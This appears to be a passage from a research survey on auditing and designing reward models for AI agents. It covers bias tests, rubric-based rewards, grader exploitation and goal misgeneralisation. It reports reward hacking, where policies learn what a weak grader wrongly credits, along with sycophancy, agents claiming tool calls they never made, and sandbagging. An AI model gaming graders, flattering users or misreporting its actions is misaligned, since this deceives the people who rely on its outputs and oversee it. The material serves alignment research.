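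These measurements show where a preference becomes visible along w, which may not be where the network computes it. When Nadaf swapped blocks between the two answers to test causes, the effects hardly matched the breakdown of the score. Three of the six correlations (three qualities in each model) differed significantly from zero, and those three were negative. The location of the influential blocks also varied. In Skywork-Reward, they were in the first two layers for the helpfulness pair and in the middle of the network for the correctness pair, so an inspector couldn't monitor just one part of the network.

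The causal evidence is thin partly because it is slow to collect. On a single processor, breaking down the score of one pair takes about ten seconds, but swapping all 64 blocks for that pair takes about half an hour. Swapping them for all 695 pairs would take about two weeks per model. A company could easily supply that much computing time, so this limit could be overcome with more effort.

A harder problem is that the labels researchers give internal directions may be inaccurate. The library finds a direction for a concept such as confidence by contrasting examples with and without it, then adds some of that direction to the hidden state and measures the change in score. In Skywork-Reward, adding a unit of "confidence" raised the score by 0.77, and a unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so at least one of these directions probably contains something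 besides the concept it is named for.

### Known biases and a partial repair

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for faults, most of which people had already noticed in chatbots. Four of the models were recent and near the top of the leaderboards, including three from Skywork's second generation. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network.

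One test for length bias used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A good reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. The DeBERTa model did little better than chance with the shorter correct answer and much better with the padded one. Several recent models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

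All five models also gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure". Their accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also made a difference of 2 to 28 per cent.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without a user's suggestion, then added a suggestion to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reward model preferred the suggested answer.

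| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer (ideal: 0) | User suggests the right answer (ideal: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63 | 60 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 43 | 84 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24 | 96 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31 | 89 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58 | 99.6 |

A small test can easily miss this. In a test with Nadaf's library, an earlier Skywork model strongly penalized sycophancy, but the test used only two pairs of answers.

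The repair that Fein and colleagues propose works on the hidden state just before the head. They average the hidden states of padded answers, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction p for length. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

When the head is linear, this is the same as changing its weights, because

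w·h′ = (w − (w·p)p)·h.

This repair requires no retraining. It removes a direction p from the reward model's weights w. Suppose the hidden state has two entries, one for correctness and one for length, and w is (1, 0.5), so the model wrongly rewards length. If p is (0, 1), the repaired weights are (1, 0) and the bias is gone. Now suppose the second entry stands for agreement with the user. In real conversations, agreement often goes with being right, so the direction that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction changes the weights to (0.4, −0.3), so the reward model gives correctness less than half its original weight and penalises agreement itself.

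In experiments by Fein and colleagues, the repair reduced biases related to length and hedging, and reduced position bias in some of the models. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Applying all the repairs together lowered average accuracy on that benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. But the researchers couldn't stop the reward models from rewarding agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing the reward for agreeing with users who were right, or causing some other harm.

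The researchers also found a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between a text's score and how typical the text was of a given model's writing averaged only about 0.1 across ten language models, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some. An agent could earn some reward by imitating the style of one of those models. The researchers expect that a simple repair won't remove this bias either, because style is hard to separate from content.

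Even a successful repair needs its own audit. When the researchers removed the directions for stated confidence, the larger Skywork-Qwen model got better at preferring high confidence on questions it could answer, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.39. The same repair cut Skywork-Llama's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength and left it unchanged at half strength.

In a test closer to real use, the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each of a set of maths problems. Repairing the length bias raised the share of correct picks from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The gain was small, and the selection pressure was mild compared with that in the work of Gao and colleagues, who selected from up to 60,000 answers.

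### Disagreement with the training data

An audit also needs a standard for the right score, and human labels are an unreliable one. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model with the human judgments it had learned from. The judgments came from a public Anthropic collection of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless dialogue in each pair. The study examined two 435-million-parameter OpenAssistant reward models, one trained with this collection and one without it.

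The reward model agreed with people on 57 per cent of the pairs without the collection and on 74 per cent with it. On the remaining 26 per cent, it still gave the higher score to the dialogue that people had rejected. That figure is a share of all the pairs, although the paper's abstract describes it as if it applied to only part of the data. On 8 per cent of pairs, the model agreed with people before the training but not after it.

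The 26 per cent is not a reliable error rate, because some of the human choices may themselves be mistaken. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, label each dialogue for helpfulness and harmlessness, and by its labels 73 per cent of the pairs were ties. Where its labels favoured one dialogue, they matched the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs where both reward models had agreed with that choice, but in only 34 per cent of those where both had disagreed. In about two-thirds of the latter, GPT-4 Turbo therefore agreed with the reward models. Perhaps the person made a mistake, or perhaps language models share a misunderstanding of what people want. The researchers think noisy labels are part of the explanation, but an auditor can't tell from these numbers alone which disagreements are faults.

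Their other results are easier to interpret. Training on the collection taught the reward model to favour harmless text, which it scored 0.85 points below harmful text before training and 2.09 points above it afterwards. They also had a language model make 1 per cent of the pairs sound more or less cheerful while keeping the meaning close to the original. The change in tone altered the reward model's preferences on some dialogues, and its agreement with people fell from 74 to 71 per cent.

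### Long agent trajectories

The findings so far concern single answers or short dialogues, but the proposal is about agents, which act over many steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark built from records of agents using software tools. Each record, or trajectory, includes the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A reward model has to pick the better of two trajectories for the same task. The tasks involve refusing unsafe requests, noticing that no available tool fits, planning, or recovering from errors. The trajectories run from 2 to 64 turns and average 10.6.

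About 70 per cent of the trajectories are ordinary runs by various models, and the rest contain planted mistakes. The researchers chose pairs so that length and formatting wouldn't reveal the answer. The most common faults depend on the type of task: agents comply with unsafe requests, claim to have used tools they never called, make redundant calls or leave plans partly finished, and repeat failed calls unchanged. In one example, the agent fluently reports a fact that differs from what the tool returned, which anyone reading only the final answer will miss.

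Wang and colleagues tested reward models that output a number, reward models that write out a verdict, and general-purpose language models used as judges. All three had substantial difficulty, and their accuracy fell sharply on long trajectories.

Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Language models supplied most of the labels, and two people independently checked 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.86 for safety refusals and 0.71 for planning. If each person chose each side about half the time, 0.71 means they disagreed on roughly one planning pair in seven. An auditor couldn't certify a reward model for planning much more precisely than that, and a far more capable agent would presumably make plans that are harder for people to compare.

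### Finding faults and ruling them out

One example proves that a reward model has a fault, but ruling out faults requires checking every case. The token study did that for one-token answers to a few questions. The bias tests couldn't, because each one covers only a bias that someone has already thought of. Researchers had been working on length bias for years before Fein and colleagues reported that reward models are also sensitive to the order of the options. A reward model could pass tests for every known bias and still have unknown ones.

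Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to identify what a reward encourages without using a checklist. Their program, Obj-Disco, examines how a language model's answers change while it trains on the reward. It picks out the prompts where its current explanation of the reward fits worst, and a second language model proposes a plain-language objective, such as conciseness, that might account for the difference. The program keeps the proposal that reduces the error most, checks that other models can score it consistently from its description, and repeats. This produces a short list of objectives that together predict the score. On popular public reward models, such lists captured more than 90 per cent of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety training, the program also found that the reward unintentionally encouraged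 a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts.

This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to understand a trained reward model rather than write a readable one from the start, as *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) does. It still falls well short of verification. The 90 per cent is an average over answers that the model in training happened to write, and an agent that searches for high scores will look for the cases in the other 10 per cent. The program also requires a completed training run to study, so developers would have to train one agent on an unapproved reward model before deciding whether to approve it for the next.

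There is still a good case for auditing if the reward model is kept separate. Auditors can run it on any text without an agent acting on the scores. They can also search small spaces completely, which could be useful when an agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. If a thousand actions are permitted, auditors can score all of them in any situation they choose. If they find a fault, they can change the head's weights before training starts, so that the agent never learns from it. Without a separate reward model, they would have to look for the same preferences inside the agent.

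The audits so far have been narrow, though. Except for the searches over tokens, they used text written by people or current language models, and most of the bias tests used questions with known answers. A far more capable agent would write things that no existing dataset contains, about questions nobody can answer, and auditors can't sample its work until someone has trained it.

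## A reward made of 329 readable criteria

Developers could build a reward from criteria that people can read, instead of leaving auditors to work out what a trained reward model favours. Gaebler and colleagues tried this in September 2026 with Anthropic's published constitution, a long prose document about how its language model Claude should behave. They turned it into a rubric of 329 criteria, fitted weights for 89 of them, and trained three other companies' models on the weighted sum.

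### Turning a constitution into criteria

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the first draft of the rubric. Each criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with a description of every level, and notes for the grader. For example, the criterion "Firm under seemingly compelling arguments" applies when a user argues for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. The answer scores 0 if the model holds its position, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it treats the argument as possibly decisive.

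Gaebler and colleagues revised the draft rubric to meet four requirements. The first is coverage, which means the rubric should include every behaviour that matters. Otherwise, changing one weight could shift behaviour that nobody is scoring. The second is coherence, which means each criterion should cover one behaviour. They split the criterion for political balance into two, one for liberal and one for conservative argument, so that the scores could distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. The third is monotonicity, which means a higher score should always indicate more of the same thing. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so each fault has its own criterion. The fourth is judgeability, which means a grader must be able to score the criterion from the information available to it.

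This last requirement kept behaviours such as deliberate underperformance out of the rubric, because nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model could have done better. That makes sense for a rubric, but people would very much want to know whether a highly capable agent was hiding its abilities.

Sycophancy and discrimination are also hard to judge from one answer, since praise for a poem may be flattery or may be deserved. To test for sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and compares the two. If the model rates a poem 4 out of 5 for a user who loves it and 3 for a user who gives no opinion, the answer has shifted towards what the user wants to hear. One criterion measures this shift, and another measures the opposite shift, when a model disagrees to seem independent. To test for discrimination, the grader makes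 the same comparison after removing names, pronouns and other signs of a person's identity, unless the task depends on them.

About 60 per cent of the 329 criteria concern avoiding harm or being helpful. To reduce grading, the researchers kept only the criteria whose scores varied enough in at least one experiment, plus any they planned to adjust. The threshold was an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which a yes-or-no criterion reaches when it applies to one answer in ten. A criterion that applies to one answer in a hundred has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it drops out. Dropping rare criteria is reasonable when estimating weights from a few hundred examples, but the worst behaviour is usually rare, and the 240 dropped criteria had no influence on the reward.

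### Fitting the weights

The reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + β₂φ₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y),

where each φ is the score on one criterion and each β is its weight. This is the same form that Brown and colleagues assumed for their short tests of a robot's values.

To find the weights, Gaebler and colleagues prepared several answers to each prompt that differed in the behaviour they were studying. The model they were about to train read the whole constitution, picked the best answer, then picked the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all. It produced about 800 rankings. The researchers then chose the weights that made these rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. At each step, the chance of picking answer y is

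exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum covers the answers still available. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first is the top choice with probability 0.67. The second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49.

On questions about helpfulness and harm, the fitted rewards for two of the three models agreed with five public reward models about as closely as the public models agreed with one another. The third model's reward agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was lower in the other experiments. The researchers add that close agreement isn't necessarily good, because public reward models have their own biases.

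A single weight can also be misread when two criteria nearly always rise and fall together. Weights of +3 and −2 on such a pair would rank answers almost exactly as +1 and 0 would, and 800 rankings may not be enough to tell the two versions apart. Someone who saw only the −2 would conclude that the reward discourages a behaviour that it barely affects in practice.

### Changing one weight at a time

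The three models were Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. For each version of the reward, Gaebler and colleagues took the highest-scoring answer from each prompt's pool and trained the model to reproduce it. The prompts, pools and training procedure stayed the same, so any difference between the trained models had to come from the weights. They used a separate OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rate the political lean, helpfulness and harmfulness of the new answers.

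The political experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 topics. The researchers trained on 1,000 questions from 18 topics and held back the other seven, which included abortion, guns and climate. To the original reward they added

(β/2) · σ · (conservative argument − liberal argument),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward and β ranged from −3 to 3, with further runs at plus and minus infinity. As β rose, all three models gave more conservative answers, including on the held-back topics. The trained models covered about as wide a range as existing public and commercial ones, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of it.

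The second experiment used requests where people had judged the more helpful answer to be less safe. Each pool usually contained a harmful answer, a safer one, a softened version of the harmful one and a refusal. The researchers raised the weights on four helpfulness criteria, such as "treating the user as an intelligent adult", and left the weights on the harm criteria unchanged. As the models became more helpful, they also became more harmful, even on kinds of harmful request they hadn't trained on. The conflict remains, but readable weights let developers choose a compromise without collecting new comparisons.

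The two adjustments were mostly independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, mainly Gemma at strongly conservative settings. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable, but Qwen and GPT-OSS generally followed instructions somewhat worse than before training. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

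### A wrong incentive found before training

The clearest benefit of readable weights came in the experiment on sycophancy. Claude's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Gemma was given the full text when it ranked the answers. Yet the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward would have encouraged Gemma to tell users what they wanted to hear. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

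Gaebler and colleagues noticed the wrong sign and replaced the incentive for sycophancy with a penalty before training. They penalised false independence equally, so that a model couldn't lower its sycophancy score by contradicting people. They then asked each trained model to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank as the penalty grew stronger. It also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. At the strongest penalties, the gap was smaller than in any existing model they compared.

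When Fein and colleagues tried to remove sycophancy from reward models, they also affected deserved agreement or did other harm. The 329-criterion reward scores sycophancy separately, using a comparison that leaves deserved praise alone. Developers can also automatically prevent weights with the wrong sign by requiring weights of zero or more for desirable behaviour and zero or less for undesirable behaviour. Adding this constraint gave similar results in all the experiments. It excluded the two political criteria, since neither has an agreed sign.

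The last experiment tested the effect of bias in the rankings. A model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a female or male name. Women held at least 90 per cent of the posts in one occupation and at most 10 per cent in the other. At first, between 52 and 58 per cent of the preferred answers followed the stereotype. The researchers then changed a growing share of the other preferences until every preferred answer followed it. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models learned the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed.

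The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently because of who they are, but it measures only the size of the difference, not which group benefits. A weight on that criterion therefore can't favour the stereotype, although a bias could still enter through another criterion that correlates with it. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the neural reward models trained further only on the biased pairs, while only about a quarter of the rankings used to set the rubric's weights were biased. That smaller share may account for some of the rubric's stability.

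### What the formula leaves unreadable

A person can read the 89 weights in an afternoon, but each weight multiplies a score from a language model with 12 to 20 billion parameters. This grader also writes a short justification for each score, though nobody has shown that the justification describes how the grader reached the score.

In these experiments, Gaebler and colleagues used the model they were about to train as the grader. It ranked the answers, scored them on nearly every criterion and then learned from the winning answers. If it can't detect a certain kind of flattery, the error affects all three steps, and the weights will still look normal. The reward model as a whole was therefore no smaller than the agent, and the experiments did not test an agent far more capable than its grader. The researchers scored every answer before training began, which avoided the problem that Byrnes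 raised about LeCun's fixed module. If a grader keeps training along with the agent, the meaning of its scores could gradually change.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple model of such a grader (2026):

score = true reward + bias + noise.

Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of the remaining sycophancy to noise. Even with an enormous penalty on sycophancy, the reward can favour a flattering answer if the grader happens to give that answer a low sycophancy score. They suggest averaging several gradings. This would reduce the noise but not the bias, since a grader that overrates long answers will do so every time.

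The training method put little pressure on these weaknesses. Each pool contained two to nine answers, and the researchers chose what kinds to include. If nine answers were ordinary samples from the model, picking the best would produce a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats, compared with about 10 nats for the best of 60,000 in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Gaebler and colleagues say their results don't show what would happen if the model generated its own answers during training and learned to raise their scores.

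### Rubrics under stronger optimisation

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested rubric-based training on medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model, with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. The grader decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight.

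To check the graders, the researchers used a panel of three leading models from different companies. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit but which all three models marked as unmet.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on untrained answers, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel on untrained answers, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
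| New credit that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in answer length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

On medical answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader gave undeserved credit for about one criterion in ten. By the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved, because the policy had learned what the grader would wrongly accept. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their share of undeserved credit rose by about the same amount, 25 percentage points.

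Most of the errors were simple. Sometimes a criterion asked for two things and the grader accepted an answer that gave only one, such as a drug's dose without the required warning. Sometimes the grader credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, with nearly the same mix of error types.

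Mahmoud and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models that graded themselves in the constitution experiments. It agreed with the panel on about 90 per cent of criteria. If it were equally accurate on the constitution's criteria, it would get about nine of the 89 scores for each answer wrong. The tasks differ, and Gaebler and colleagues gave their graders worked examples, so the actual number of errors could be higher or lower.

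The rubrics remained a problem even with a better grader. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel compared its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

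About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding something or on whether the claims were true. People can list what a good answer should mention far more easily than all the ways it might mislead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described this problem of missing attributes, and here anyone can see it by reading the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation, and they didn't test whether adding negative criteria would help. The rubric made from Claude's constitution has many criteria for bad behaviour, including false certainty, so it may hold up better, but nobody has trained an agent on it in this way.

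The panel's members agreed with human experts about as much as experts in comparable tests agreed with one another, but they are also language models and could miss the same errors as the graders. Results on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, support the main finding about graders. The policy's score peaked at step 200 with the weak grader and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept most of its gain to the end.

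Researchers have proposed some partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy never trains against the same list for long. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best and raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3 per cent on one test and 7 per cent on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faults in rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to decide when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and needed no other judge. But the panel applied the same rubric, so the measure can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

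### Whether values fit a weighted sum

A plain weighted sum can't represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose a reward has two features, one for detail and one for a dangerous subject. People want more detail about baking bread and less about making a nerve agent. The first preference requires a positive weight on detail and the second a negative one, so no pair of weights fits both.

One solution is to add a term for the combination of the two features. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does this in a reward called PARED. Its 44 terms are eight features, including length, topic and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the squares and products of those features. The weights are learned by distinguishing expert answers from the model's own. A small model that had already trained on 4,000 expert answers beat its original version in 79.0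 per cent of decided comparisons. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8 per cent, while training on the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness lowered it to 73.8. However, the effect of one feature now depends on the other seven, so the weights are harder to read. Wiliński and colleagues also warn that using a few readable features doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

The other option is to put the combination into a criterion, such as "gives detail that helps someone cause harm". The constitution's rubric does this. The formula stays simple, but the difficult part of the judgement, deciding what counts as harmful detail, moves into the grader, which nobody can read.

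*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) creates a new rubric for each task. A manager agent questions the person who wants the work done and turns the answers into weighted criteria, which other agents follow. People can change the weights without retraining anything. The method assumes that the person's preferences are complete (any two results can be compared) and transitive (the comparisons never form a circle). The training data used existing rubrics as a stand-in for what people wanted, so the experiments couldn't test whether a weighted sum was the right way to represent their preferences.

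More complicated formulas would still produce a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when that is enough in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. They prove that preferences over courses of events fit this description if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Completeness and transitivity are the first two. The third, independence, says that if A is better than B, a gamble on A stays better than the same gamble on B, whatever the other prize is. The fourth, continuity, says that if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. These four are the classic axioms of expected utility, and they give a number u to each whole course of events. The fifth lets people split that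 number into rewards for single steps. It requires that for any first step t,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ · (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ is a discount that may depend on t. What has just happened can make the difference between A and B count for less, but it can't reverse the preference.

Reasonable people violate some of these conditions. A parent with one ticket and two children may not mind which child gets it but still prefer to toss a coin, because that is fair. Since both outcomes have the same score, the coin toss must have that score too, so preferring the toss violates independence. Designers can often repair such cases by describing the outcome in more detail, here by including how the parent chose, but this adds to the list of features.

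Absolute limits violate continuity, the fourth condition. If no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of helping to build a weapon of mass destruction, no gamble meets that condition. A weighted sum with finite weights can't represent such a limit, because enough helpfulness can always outweigh the harm. In some runs, Gaebler and colleagues gave one criterion infinite weight by first selecting the answers that scored best on it and then using the rest of the reward only to break ties. This can represent an absolute limit, though it is no longer a weighted sum, and they used it for sycophancy, helpfulness and political lean, not for harm.

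*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) mainly disputes completeness, the assumption that a person always prefers one of two options or values them equally. It argues that people often have values with no common measure, and that it isn't irrational to leave some options unranked. For example, someone may be unable to choose between a career in music and one in medicine. If they valued the two equally, a slightly higher salary in music would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Any scalar reward has to score one career higher or score them equally, and neither describes this person. The paper also argues that preferences are a poor foundation for alignment because people construct them from deeper values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out.

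If an agent has to make a single choice between two acceptable options and neither is better, a reward that picks one does no harm. This defense of the reward is less convincing for an agent that makes many such choices for other people, since it will settle all of them the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards for its social role, such as general assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. A rubric based on a constitution partly follows this approach, because its criteria describe how an assistant should behave rather than what raters happened to like. But the weighted sum turns those standards back into a single ranking.

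### Who sets the weights

Anthropic wrote the constitution, and its model turned the text into criteria. The models in training set the starting weights through their rankings, and the researchers then changed whichever weights they wanted. The public took no part in these steps.

The constitution also left room for interpretation. All three models were given the same text, but sycophancy got a positive weight from one model's rankings, a near-zero weight from another's and a negative weight from the third's. Gaebler and colleagues say that an interpretable reward doesn't determine whose values a model should follow or how to balance them. But it makes those choices visible, so if a company published its weights, outsiders could see a political tilt and object to it. The same experiment shows how easily a company that kept its weights private could add such a tilt.

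Asking more people doesn't determine the right weights, even if each person could write down exact ones. Suppose Ann gives helpfulness a weight of 3 and harm −1, while Ben gives them 1 and −3. The average is 2 and −2, so an answer with 6 units of help and 5 of harm scores 12 − 10 = +2, which is better than a refusal, which scores 0. If Ben instead writes his weights as 2 and −6, none of his own choices change, but the average becomes 2.5 and −3.5, and the same answer scores 15 − 17.5 = −2.5, below the refusal. Ann's and Ben's preferences don't determine which scale is right, so whoever combines the weights has to decide how much each person counts.

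## Agents that learn something other than the reward they were given

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on a scale, and developers build a reward model that scores every situation exactly as the two of them would, including ones nobody has thought of. The developers would still have to show that an agent trained on this model pursues what it rewards. An experiment with a video game shows that people can understand a reward function and still not know what the agent is optimising for, even when the function is one line long and entirely correct. This contradicts Leike and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that understanding the reward function is enough to know this.

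### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The coin was at the right end of every training level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably.

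The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach and changed nothing else in the game. The agents still moved through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every level, so the rewards favoured neither. The reward function gives different rewards for the two behaviours in the new levels, but by then training was over.

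Much of this failure doesn't show up in the scores, because an agent that runs to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the original experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin.

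Agents went for the coin far more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2 per cent of the 100,000 training levels, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

In other games, agents needed more varied training to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the mouse kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

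These remedies worked because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features never vary during any training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. No one could tell from its training whether it had learned to book restaurants or to book whatever she prefers.

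### Competence with the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new situation has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They count a model as capable of a task if developers could quickly get it to do the task well, for example with a different prompt or a little more training. The model needn't represent the wrong goal or "want" it in any deeper sense.

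The paper's main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It gets a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which was a capability failure that did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles skilfully, followed the partner everywhere and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following as the penalties mounted, even though it could see its own past rewards.

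Langosco and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were only following fixed responses. On simulated paths in a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that always headed for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered about when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so nobody can yet run this test on a language model.

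When a substitute goal earns as much reward as the real one, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the substitute if it is simpler or gives more frequent signs of progress. In one of their games, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather keys it could never use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

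An agent can also create the new situation by becoming more capable. In a small world from Shah and colleagues, the reward function correctly gives an agent a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent is still bad at chopping, it always earns more by chopping faster, so its early experience fits both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once the agent became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing, because a few always grew back. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

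None of this establishes how often such failures happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, although the agent that followed its partner came from another team's work and wasn't built for that purpose.

### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers often divide the problem into *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*, terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the trained system's own objective matches the training objective. If people want the agent to get the coin, CoinRun's reward is outer aligned, but the agent isn't inner aligned.

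Hubinger and colleagues apply "inner alignment" only to systems that search through options for those that score well on an internally represented objective. They distinguish these from systems that have merely been optimised for a purpose. Engineers have optimised bottle caps to hold water in, for example, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Nobody showed that the CoinRun agent searches in this way, so Shah and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any gap between the training objective and the objective that best describes the agent's behaviour.

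Leike and colleagues' reward-result gap is close to this looser meaning. A reward function inferred from the CoinRun agent's policy would reward reaching the right end of the level, whereas the real one rewards getting the coin.

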